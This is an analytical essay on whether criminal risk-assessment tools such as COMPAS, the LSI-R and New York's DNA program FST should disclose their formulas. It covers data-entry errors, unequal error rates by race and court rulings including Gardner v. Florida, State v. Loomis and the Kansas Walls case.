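Cofone and Strandburg expect some agencies to reply that they don't know their error rates. They argue that an agency that can't produce an error profile for an important tool has failed a minimum standard, and that policymakers might ban the tool. That is reasonable if the agency has never checked, but no agency can observe what people kept in jail would have done if released. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest looking at how ratings are distributed across groups, which doesn't require knowing who was rated correctly. This is weaker evidence of bad design than error rates are, because the groups may have different criminal records. Their most persuasive reply is that a duty to report would make agencies collect data that many now neglect.

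An agency suspected of hiding poor work could skew its own calculation by choosing a favourable period or a narrow definition of failure. Cofone and Strandburg would require it to publish its methods along with the results, but an independent evaluator with individual case records would be a better check. That check requires some disclosure first, but the records would go confidentially to a researcher and give defendants nothing to game.

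An error profile also can't show whether errors come from a bad formula or bad data entry. Colombia's software mostly calculated correctly from false answers. If the officers in one courthouse were quicker to record Black defendants as unemployed, the profile would show a racial gap, and publishing every weight would not explain it. To find the cause, the evaluator would have to compare a sample of the entries with payslips, court files and other evidence.

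### The agencies' side

Agencies also have honest reasons to resist disclosure, including the staff time needed to answer challenges. Published details give defence lawyers more to dispute, and some would dispute a correct score to delay a hearing or get a better plea offer. If a county carried out 20,000 assessments a year and lawyers challenged 5% of them, at three hours of staff time each, the county would spend 3,000 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Smaller counties might have nobody qualified to answer questions about the statistics.

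How much of that time would be wasted depends on how often the challenges uncovered mistakes, which is hard to know while the forms stay secret. The effort required also depends on what the county discloses. Checking whether Marvin has a job takes a phone call. A dispute over the weights may need expert witnesses, but the county could reuse much of their work in later cases.

Another worry is that rules become rigid once an agency publishes them. In 1983 Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who later became a judge, considered a rule that prosecutors must pursue every cocaine sale above 50 grams and no others. He predicted, in a passage Tuttle quotes, that "People will change their conduct to take advantage of lacunae". The crack cases support his prediction, although in those cases it was prosecutors who changed their conduct.

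Publishing a risk formula could also make officials more rigid. A judge may hesitate to depart from a public table because a departure that goes wrong is easy to criticise. An agency may put off correcting a weight because it would have to explain why it scored earlier defendants differently.

However, a secret formula also gives the same result for the same answers, so publishing it can't make the arithmetic more rigid. Publication can only affect how willing people are to override the result or revise the tool. The law can require regular review, as it does every year for PATTERN, the federal prison tool.

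## How secrecy hides errors and unequal treatment

The last step of the gaming argument is to weigh the harm that secrecy prevents against the benefit of openness, much of which comes from catching mistakes. A score can be wrong because an officer entered a false answer, because the formula differs from its official description, or because the developers used data on people unlike those the tool now rates. A tool can also be accurate on average and still make harmful mistakes far more often about one group than another. Finding these faults requires disclosing different kinds of information, most of which would not help a defendant cheat.

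### One wrong answer

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he came up for parole in New York. He had a job and a home arranged and no disciplinary infraction in the previous decade. In July 2016 the board denied him parole, listing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct among its concerns. Rebecca Wexler, a defence lawyer he wrote to, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

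New York's version of COMPAS measures prison misconduct with two inputs, the official disciplinary record and question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez saw on his form that his evaluator had ticked "yes", and he knew this was wrong. He couldn't see how much the answer counted, so he compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man also had a "yes", and when staff reassessed him and changed it to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

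In September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody reassessed the prisoner. He filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, and this time the board released him.

His own answers were enough to reveal the error, but he needed the weight of question 19 to show that it mattered. Secrecy only partly explains why the score was not corrected, although Wexler argues in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) that he could not persuade anyone to correct it without the weights, and Rudin and colleagues draw the same conclusion. He did persuade the coordinator, and the prison could have changed one box and run the program again without showing anyone the weights. He mainly lacked an official with a duty to do it. Still, a published weight would have let him tell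 the board in one sentence what his score should have been, without depending on another prisoner's luck.

Secrecy about question 19 did nothing to prevent gaming by prisoners, since an official answers it.

Nobody knows how often this sort of mistake happens. Rudin and colleagues suggest that on a form with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form, which is a little high. At that rate, if errors are independent, a form with 137 questions would contain 1.4 of them on average, and about a quarter of forms would have none. Many of the errors would also fall on questions that don't count toward the risk scores. But the violence score depends on up to 26 questions, so about 23% of the people given one would have at least one wrong input. For the PSA, which has nine items, about 9% would.

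Some mistakes help the person scored, who then has no reason to report them. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which staff mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, open scoring system. He was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Publishing a formula lets anyone who has the file, such as a prosecutor, check the score, although, as this case shows, it doesn't stop staff from making errors.

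Outsiders can't check a COMPAS score in this way. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and very low scores for future violence. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1 out of 10. Another had nine arrests and a charge of attempted murder, and also scored 1. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left some out. This may be too strong, because age can lower the score of someone with a violent history, as with the 51-year-old in the COMPAS manual. Some of the Broward scores may therefore be correct under the formula. A researcher who had the weights could determine in minutes whether each score was an error.

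### A formula that differs from its description

Rudin and colleagues found these cases while trying to work out the COMPAS formula from public records. In the manual's equation for the violence score, only two inputs, current age and age at first arrest, lower the total. At any given age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people who have just been arrested for the first time and have no points for anything else. If the published equation were accurate, those lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

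Each additional year of age lowers the raw violence score by an estimated 0.205 up to the age of about 22, 0.070 from then until about 34, and only 0.026 after 48. Three years of ageing would take about 0.6 off an 18-year-old's score and less than 0.1 off a 50-year-old's. The estimate comes from 92 people who seemed to have no points for anything except age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tried to use each person's criminal history to predict the rest of the score. Even flexible machine-learning methods predicted it poorly, so they concluded that the scores might depend less on criminal history than people assume. If so, the scores might depend more on answers that reflect poverty, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. They also listed more ordinary explanations, including flaws in the county's records and a different way of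 counting past offences.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, in passages that Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder. They said that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one, and Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation. Jackson and Mendoza also said that the manual was for practitioners and did not cover how the company transforms its variables. They pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges.

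Northpointe's reply on age comes close to conceding the point, since it implies that the real formula involves steps the manual leaves out. The company made the stronger case on criminal history. When Rudin and colleagues reran the analysis with arrests, they found a clearer pattern and accepted that cleaner records might reveal how the score uses a person's past. After two rounds of publication, the answer is still a conjecture that only the company can confirm. Rudin and colleagues noticed that the company had changed its position by 2020 and was trying to make its model public under a patent.

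A loose description of a risk score can mislead judges. A judge who thinks a defendant's youth makes him riskier may count it again when the score already counts it heavily, and she can't correct for this without knowing how heavily. She might also wrongly assume that the violence score reflects the current charge. In the Broward data, a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier charges received a violence score of 1. The published list of items is enough to prevent the mistake about the charge, but a judge would need to know the weights to avoid the mistake about age.

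### What the source code showed in New York

Rudin and colleagues had to infer from results that a formula departed from its description, but in New York a defence expert read the program itself. The city's medical examiner had developed the program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. FST calculated how much more probable the lab's evidence would be if the defendant's DNA was in the mixture than if it wasn't. In the gun case against Kevin Johnson, this ratio was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

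The lab used FST in about 1,350 cases from 2011 and for years refused to show defence teams the code, which it called proprietary. The secrecy wasn't needed to prevent gaming, because a defendant can't change his DNA. In 2016 the judge in Johnson's case, Valerie Caproni, ordered the lab to give the defence the code, and in 2017 she made it public.

FST examined 15 places in a person's DNA, called loci, and multiplied the results together. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that defence experts found an undisclosed function that discarded a whole locus if the DNA variants there were too common. Buckleton and Curran (2020) give the threshold as a combined probability of more than 0.97 in any one of the program's four population groups. The function could therefore discard evidence that favoured the defendant.

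The lab had added the function in 2011, after taking FST offline to fix a problem with its calculations. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. A lab official later said this was unnecessary because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

Matthews and colleagues tested this claim by running the lab's own 439 validation samples with the function switched on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of them. They then compared 40 of those samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, and concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people.

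Their figures suggest the practical effect was small. In 28,000 comparisons, FST wrongly linked someone to a sample 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off. The lab would have called the support at least "moderate" for nine of the false links with the function on and five with it off. Five results changed from clearing a person to implicating him, and about as many changed the other way. The lab may well be right that FST was generally reliable, and Matthews and colleagues found no sign that it had set out to hurt defendants, but a defendant whose result had changed could not have known.

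Testing FST from the outside had not revealed the function. Before the code became public, a New York defence team ran its own program on the lab's validation samples, got different answers in some cases and could not work out why. Nor could anyone have checked which answer was correct. As Matthews and colleagues explain, scientists generally hold that a likelihood ratio has no true value, even when they know exactly whose DNA is in the sample.

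FST is far more complicated than a bail score, and a nine-item formula has fewer places to hide a function. In short tools, the equivalent fault is an undisclosed step in converting an input to points, as seems to have happened with age in COMPAS. Publishing the weights and the rules for calculating each input would expose such a step, and the code would matter only if the program did not follow those weights and rules.

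### Scales built for other people

A formula can work exactly as described and still be the wrong one for the person it scores. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp point out in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that Northpointe developed its general and violent recidivism scales for people already under court-ordered supervision. Broward County also used them on people it had just arrested, even though COMPAS has a separate pretrial scale. A judge setting bail mainly needs to know whether the defendant will come to court and stay out of trouble for a few months, but the recidivism scales predict new offences over a longer period, usually two years.

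Broward's scores still put people in roughly the right order. Flores and colleagues found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. A tool can keep ranking people this way in a new population even when the rearrest rate for each label has changed.

Rodríguez's score measured his risk of misconduct in prison, but the board was deciding whether to let him out. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, reports that research on COMPAS has focused much more on reoffending after release than on misconduct in custody. The score that counted against him therefore came from one of the less tested parts of the system.

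An agency's choice of reference group can also distort a COMPAS rating. Suppose a man's raw score is higher than 45% of the scores in a prison reference group. That puts him in the fifth decile, which counts as medium risk. If the same raw score is higher than 72% of the scores in a probation group, he falls in the eighth decile, which counts as high risk. His answers and the weights are the same in both cases, so he would need to know which group the agency chose to explain the difference.

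A reference group can also be out of date. Rudin and colleagues note that the relationship between age and crime has changed dramatically in many parts of the United States. A formula built on an earlier generation could overstate the risk that young defendants pose today. An agency can guard against this by publishing when and where the developers collected their data and by testing the tool on recent local cases. Neither measure reveals anything a defendant could exploit.

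### Unequal error rates

The best-known criticism of COMPAS was made without access to its formula. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of more than 11,000 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, then checked who was arrested again and compared the results by race. It found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score.

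ProPublica's analysis contained a mistake that was found three years later. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the journalists had kept people in the two-year data if they had been free for two years or had reoffended. People who had been free for less than two years were therefore included only if they had reoffended. This added 998 reoffenders to a dataset that should have had 6,216 people, and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The table gives the figures before and after his correction.

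| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding, in the second row, still holds because the calculation uses only people who did not reoffend. In the last row, the share of people rated medium or high who were not rearrested is 48%, up from 39% in the original data.

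Northpointe based its defence on the last row. Its standard, predictive parity, treats a tool as fair if people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race. In the original data, about six in ten people rated medium or high in each group reoffended. The company accused the journalists of ignoring the groups' different rearrest rates. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had taken them into account.

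Both sides' figures can be right at once, because of a piece of arithmetic that Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers drew attention to after the dispute began:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d

Here *p* is the share of a group that is rearrested, *v* is the share of people with a high rating who are rearrested, and *d* is the share of rearrested people to whom the tool had given a high rating. With Barenstein's corrected rearrest rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, a tool with *v* at 55% and *d* at 60% for both groups would have false-positive rates of 37% and 21%, respectively. This gap of 16 percentage points compares with 21 in the real data. The real gap is wider mostly because COMPAS gave a medium or high rating to 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and only 51% of the white ones.

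So a large gap was almost unavoidable once the rearrest rates differed. Whether it is acceptable depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes, which no one could determine from the COMPAS weights.

Knowing the formula would also have helped test ProPublica's claim that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. That claim came from a logistic regression in which the journalists sorted people into three broad age bands. If age affects the score along a curve, as Rudin and colleagues believe, bands are a poor approximation, especially for the young. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so part of the apparent effect of race may have been an effect of age. When Rudin and colleagues removed the estimated effect of age, knowing a person's race hardly improved their predictions of the rest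 of the score. They present this as a hypothesis because they had none of the interview answers about work, school and drugs, which might vary by race.

Explaining the gap between the groups therefore required the formula, and everyone outside the company had to guess.

Open data doesn't guarantee that errors are corrected quickly. Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and many researchers testing ideas about fairness all used ProPublica's files without noticing the extra reoffenders. But Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, and nobody can check the data behind COMPAS in the same way.

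### Whether audits of outcomes can replace the formula

The most important study of COMPAS, done in Broward, needed only scores and arrests. A defender of secrecy could reasonably conclude that an agency can publish those data for researchers to test and keep the weights hidden. For finding unequal error rates, an audit of outcomes is better than publishing the formula, because a false-positive rate depends on who the tool scores and what they go on to do, and nobody could calculate it from the weights alone.

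It is much worse at finding the other faults.

| Fault | What reveals it | Would an audit of outcomes find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry for one person | The person's own answers, plus the weights or a rerun to show whether it mattered | No |
| Formula unlike its description | The weights and the rules for calculating each input, plus the code if the program is complex | Rarely |
| Scale built for other people | The reference group, a description of the development data and local validation | Partly |
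| Unequal error rates | Scores, outcomes and group membership | Yes, for people who were released |
| Cause of unequal error rates | The weights and a checked sample of answers | No |

Average accuracy can hide individual mistakes. In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS was right about 66% of people, so out of 10,000 it would be wrong about some 3,400. If staff had put a false answer on 200 of those 10,000 forms, the tool's accuracy could change by at most two percentage points. The auditor would have no way to tell which of the 3,400 errors came from clerical mistakes and which from the ordinary difficulty of predicting what people do. The wrong answer to question 19 could have harmed Rodríguez even in a prison system whose scores passed every statistical test.

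An audit of outcomes also cannot show which factors a score counts. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues ask whether a tool should count old convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime, and whether a missed court date should ever stop counting. Including those convictions might make the predictions more accurate, so the tool would do better in the audit because of something many people would consider unjust. Eric Loomis, who challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin, wanted to know how the formula used his sex, which he could not have learned from arrest figures.

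The outcome data are also unreliable. Audits usually count arrests, because nobody can observe all the crimes people commit. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. If police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second, they will record 150 reoffenders in the first and 100 in the second. A tool that rated people from the first neighbourhood as riskier would look accurate, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that even arrests for violent crime, which many researchers treat as a fair measure, vary with the offender's race. Publishing the tool's weights wouldn't solve this problem either. Solving it would take outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about offences they were never arrested for.

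Records of race have faults too. Bao and colleagues report a study in which officers recorded people's race inconsistently, except for those they recorded as Black. COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race, while official statistics treat it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. An audit comparing Hispanic and white defendants could therefore be badly wrong, even if one comparing Black and white defendants is fairly accurate.

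As a compromise between auditing outcomes and publishing the formula, an agency might let outsiders run invented people through the software. This would have caught a curved age effect at once. With a simple tool, however, it also reveals the formula. If the program reported the total score, an outsider could recover every weight in Marvin's tool with six runs, one for a form with no points and one for each item. If it reported only low, medium or high, this would take more runs. Rodríguez and his fellow prisoners did much the same thing when they compared their forms side by side, except that they had to use real people's scores.

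## Challenging a score in court

Audits miss the sort of mistake that Glenn Rodríguez found on his own COMPAS form. The practical reason for letting people contest their scores is to catch such errors. A vendor could partly answer this argument by making fewer errors, since its strength depends on how many there are.

A state that takes away someone's liberty owes him reasons he can understand and dispute, even if its decision is right. Someone who knows only that he scored 8 out of 10 can't tell whether his record, his age or an answer in the interview raised the score. So he can't argue that the factor deserves less weight, or work out what to change before his next hearing.

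A defendant may have reason to dispute a fact's importance even when the fact is correct. Marvin, the invented defendant with ten points, got four of them for missing two court dates. Suppose he missed both in the week his mother was in hospital. The form is accurate, so he has nothing to correct, but a lawyer who knew the weights could tell the judge that he would otherwise have six points and be medium risk. If the county kept the weights secret, she could still offer the excuse but couldn't show how much the missed dates added to his score.

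### Human judges are opaque too

One objection is that requiring disclosure holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision. A secret formula at least gives the same score for the same answers.

American courts already accept some secrecy in human judgments at sentencing. Federal judges may keep a probation officer's sentencing recommendation from the defendant. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Wall, Blanco and colleagues, 2017), the federal appeals courts have uniformly upheld this practice, provided the defendant can review the facts behind the recommendation. A COMPAS score can look much the same, since the defendant sees the facts about himself but not how they led to the score.

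The objection that judges are opaque too is a good argument against banning every tool that people can't fully explain, but it is a weaker defence of secrecy. A judge couldn't publish everything that goes on in her mind, but Northpointe could print its weights on one page. A faulty weight also affects everyone the tool scores, while one judge's quirks affect only the people who come before her.

A judge can also ask a probation officer why he thinks someone is dangerous. Officers in Wisconsin couldn't have explained a COMPAS score in the same way. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes the state corrections department's manual, which reminded staff that their training hadn't covered how the tool weighted its questions and told them to consult a supervisor if a court wanted a witness on the weights. Whatever access equivant gave the department, the staff filling in the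 forms evidently didn't know the weights.

Holding people and formulas to the same standard would still require some disclosure. A judge would expect an officer who called someone high risk to name the main facts behind his opinion and say roughly how much each mattered. For a tool that adds up eight items, that means disclosing the items and their weights. For a complex machine-learning model, a list of the most influential facts might be the best available explanation, and it would be about as good as the officer's.

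### Secret information at sentencing

The main American precedent on secret information at sentencing involved a written report, not an algorithm. In 1973 a Florida man named Gardner killed his wife. The jury recommended a life sentence, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a presentence report, a background report that probation staff prepare for the judge. Part of it was confidential, and neither side's lawyers had seen that part. Florida's highest court upheld the sentence without reading the confidential part.

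The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the sentence in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two others, concluded that Florida had denied Gardner due process by sentencing him partly on information he "had no opportunity to deny or explain".

None of Florida's arguments for secrecy concerned gaming. The state said witnesses would speak frankly to investigators only if promised confidentiality. Stevens answered that such promises also encourage gossip and may commit investigators to not checking what they hear. Florida said disclosure would cause delays. Stevens replied that a judge could avoid them by disregarding any disputed material, and that if the material was too important to disregard, the time would be well spent. Florida also feared that showing prisoners their psychiatric evaluations could disrupt their rehabilitation. Stevens wrote that this was no reason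 to keep the report from a lawyer, and that the concern made no sense when the state planned to execute the prisoner.

Finally, Florida argued that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly. Stevens thought this ignored the contribution of defence lawyers, who check facts and also argue about how much each one should count. Marvin's lawyer can't make that second kind of argument without the weights.

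*Gardner* is of limited help to someone with a risk score. Stevens didn't speak for a majority, and the Supreme Court has since treated Justice White's separate opinion as the controlling one. That opinion rested on the need for reliable death sentences, so on a strict reading the case protects only people facing execution.

In *State v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin judge had let the defence lawyer, but not the defendant, read a presentence report. The state's Court of Appeals saw no reason to confine *Gardner* to death sentences, and reasoned that nobody was in a better position than the defendant to correct mistakes in the report. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Rosenberg (2015) relied on *Skaff* in arguing for Eric Loomis that a COMPAS score with a secret formula was much like a presentence report with a secret section.

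### The sentence in Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a proprietary risk score. After a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he was the driver. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge, Scott Horne, consider them at sentencing. Horne didn't believe Loomis's account.

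The presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that showed Loomis as high risk for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violence. The report warned that the scores weren't intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless listed the scores among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including under supervision), and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half.

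Loomis asked to be sentenced again. His expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. He thought the bar charts could easily lead a judge to overestimate the risk. The state called no witnesses. Horne refused, saying that COMPAS had only corroborated his view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

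### Why the court accepted a secret formula

On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not check whether his score was accurate because the formula was secret. He also objected that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group and used his sex as a factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but unanimously upheld his sentence.

The court found the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect because Loomis had seen his scores. His COMPAS report also listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. The judge had the same report. Loomis could also present other evidence that the scores were mistaken.

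This reasoning is persuasive only if the 21 answers produced the scores, and the court didn't quite say that they did. It said that Loomis could verify the inputs "to the extent that" his assessment rested on his answers and his public criminal record. It relied on Northpointe's manual to establish that extent, and the manual said that the scores depended largely on criminal history. Thompson had testified that they depended only on criminal history, current age and age at first offence.

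Both descriptions may have been wrong about the general score. Rudin and colleagues counted 26 questions behind it, and only five concern criminal involvement or current charges. If Wisconsin's version worked the same way, the list Loomis received left out most of the answers behind that score, and his own expert didn't know it. Wall and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the court record didn't show whether the list was complete, but added that Loomis hadn't disputed that he could get the rest.

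Loomis could have insisted on a hearing about whether COMPAS was scientifically reliable if prosecutors had used it as evidence at a trial, but Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The court instead reviewed the published studies, which had mixed results. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but its violence scale didn't. The court said it wasn't in a position to judge the research.

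Northpointe withheld details of COMPAS throughout because it considered the tool a trade secret. Preventing gaming would have been a poor reason for secrecy in this case, since Loomis couldn't have removed any of his 12 arrests by learning how much they counted toward his score.

### The dispute over sex

The two sides also disagreed about how the formula used Loomis's sex. His lawyers said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS asked everyone the same questions and then compared men with other men.

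Adding points for being male would have raised his score, but comparing him only with other men might have lowered it.

Northpointe could have settled this, and it asked to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused without giving a reason. The court then decided that using sex was acceptable on either account because it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved that Horne relied on his sex. It didn't decide whether COMPAS violated Loomis's right to equal protection, because he hadn't argued that it did.

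The state's Court of Appeals had been less comfortable. According to Rosenberg, it had trouble seeing how Loomis could be expected to explain the way a secret program took his sex into account.

### Limits and warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, judges can use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the terms of supervision.

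Presentence reports with a COMPAS score must now warn that Northpointe withholds its weights, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they rate minority offenders too harshly. The warnings also state that the company developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing, and that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. The court expected the state to update the warnings as research progressed.

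The warnings tell a judge to be cautious but not how cautious to be. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still doesn't know whether it has done so for the man in front of her, or by how much. She could ignore the score or keep using it with vague unease. The warnings also give the defendant no new information that he could use to help her assess his score.

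The prohibition is also hard to apply. A judge who decides that somebody can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score that influences the first decision influences the second. Horne mentioned COMPAS while ruling out probation, and Rosenberg wrote that the state had conceded on appeal that Horne relied on the score. The court still concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", because he had said so afterwards and his other reasons were strong. Loomis's lawyer made that conclusion easier to reach by acknowledging that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if Horne hadn't mentioned COMPAS.

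The ruling's weakest point is its heavy reliance on the score having mattered little. The court said a score can usefully add to a judge's information without deciding the case. That may be right, but extra information is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and the people whose sentences COMPAS changes are the ones who most need to examine it. If it never changes a sentence, courts lose nothing by leaving it out.

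Two justices wrote concurring opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted every judge who considered a risk tool to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She thought it was a mistake to turn away Northpointe's brief because "the court needed all the help it could get".

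*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), a law review note published that December, charges in its title that the court "failed to protect due process rights".

### The US Supreme Court declines

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Wisconsin at first waived its right to reply, but the justices requested a response and then, in March 2017, invited the federal government to give its view, according to the list of filings in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. On June 26, 2017, the Court declined to take the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

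In *Brief in Opposition*, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017) argued for Wisconsin that sentencing judges may consider almost any information, that *Gardner* applied only to death sentences, and that Loomis had received everything the judge had. They also wanted the justices to wait, since only one other state supreme court had examined the issue in any detail. That court, Indiana's, ruled in *Malenchik v. State* (2010) that scores could inform a sentence but not determine its length. It noted that defendants could present evidence against a score or challenge its usefulness in their case.

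The federal government agreed that the Court shouldn't take the case, but it was more worried about secrecy than Wisconsin was. Wall and colleagues wrote that a hidden method creates a risk of scoring errors and of a flawed statistical approach that a defendant "cannot effectively counter through other types of evidence". They noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by using public tools.

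They still thought the court was right to rule against Loomis. They read *Gardner* as concerning secret facts about the defendant that had affected the sentence. Loomis knew the facts, and in their view the formula hadn't affected his sentence. But this argument relies heavily on the distinction between facts and formula. A score of "high risk of violence" is also a claim about Loomis, and he had no way to see how COMPAS got there from a fact like "twelve arrests."

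Wall and colleagues wrote that a secret algorithm might violate due process if, for example, a defendant couldn't see the facts entered about him, or if the score formed part of a sentencing "matrix" or set a presumptive prison term. The release tables that counties use with the PSA are similar to a matrix like this, though the PSA's formula is public. A county that built such a table around a secret score would be much closer to the government's matrix example than Wisconsin was.

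### What a Kansas court made the state release

Three days before the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, a defendant in Kansas won access to more of his assessment than Loomis had. The Kansas Court of Appeals' *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017) concerned the LSI-R, the 54-item interview tool. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the guidelines called for probation, but his LSI-R score labelled him high risk.

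Under Kansas law, a judge could assign someone like Walls to community corrections, instead of the ordinary probation run by court staff, only if the LSI-R rated him at least moderate risk. Walls objected that he had no history of violence, no drug or alcohol problem and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record. He asked to see the assessment, but the court gave him just the cover page, which had only numbers under general headings.

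A statute requires judges to give defence lawyers the presentence report and "other diagnostic reports", and the state argued that the LSI-R was not a diagnostic report. The trial judge agreed, because he thought only a medical provider could make a diagnosis. The state didn't argue that Walls or anybody else would game the LSI-R.

The appeal court rejected this. Under the state's own court rules, the assessment was part of the presentence report, so the statute covered it regardless of what "diagnostic" meant. The court also held that withholding it violated due process, because the law required the judge to rely on the score and Walls couldn't challenge information he hadn't seen. The court cancelled the sentence and ordered the trial court to let Walls see the questions, his answers and the number assigned to each before sentencing him again.

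The court excluded proprietary material from the order, noting that Walls hadn't asked for any. With the LSI-R, this exclusion does the defendant little harm. Every item is worth one point, so he can add up the score from his completed form and see which answers raised it. Without the scoring guide, though, he might struggle to show that an officer should have rated his job or his friendships more generously. With a weighted tool such as COMPAS, the same order would leave out most of the calculation.

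If preventing gaming were a strong reason for secrecy in any case, it would be in this one, because the LSI-R depends so much on what people say about themselves. But Walls had already given his interview answers, so disclosure could not have changed them. The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

In 2025 the Kentucky Attorney General let a prison black out the same information that a Kansas court had ordered released. The two rulings don't conflict directly, because the Kentucky prisoner, Donald Lynch, had made a records request and wasn't contesting a sentence. The table compares what each person could see.

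| | Loomis (Wisconsin, 2016) | Walls (Kansas, 2017) | Lynch (Kentucky, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 21, on criminal record | All | Withheld |
| His own answers | The same 21 | All | Withheld |
| Number given to each answer | Withheld | All | Withheld |
| Overall scores | Released | Released | Released |
| Formula or publisher's materials | Withheld | Excluded, not requested | Not requested |
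| Ground for withholding | Trade secret | Wording of a statute | Officers' privilege, copyright, contract |

Lynch is in the worst position of the three because he can't even check for a clerical error. His situation also closely resembles one of the federal government's examples of a possible due process violation, in which a person has no access to the facts behind his score, though the government was writing about sentencing.

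### Making the state prove that a tool works

A defendant who has every answer and weight used to calculate his score still can't show that the tool works badly for people like him. He would also need to know what happened to hundreds of others who were scored. In Canada, a prisoner won a ruling that the prison service is responsible for checking whether its tools work for people like him.

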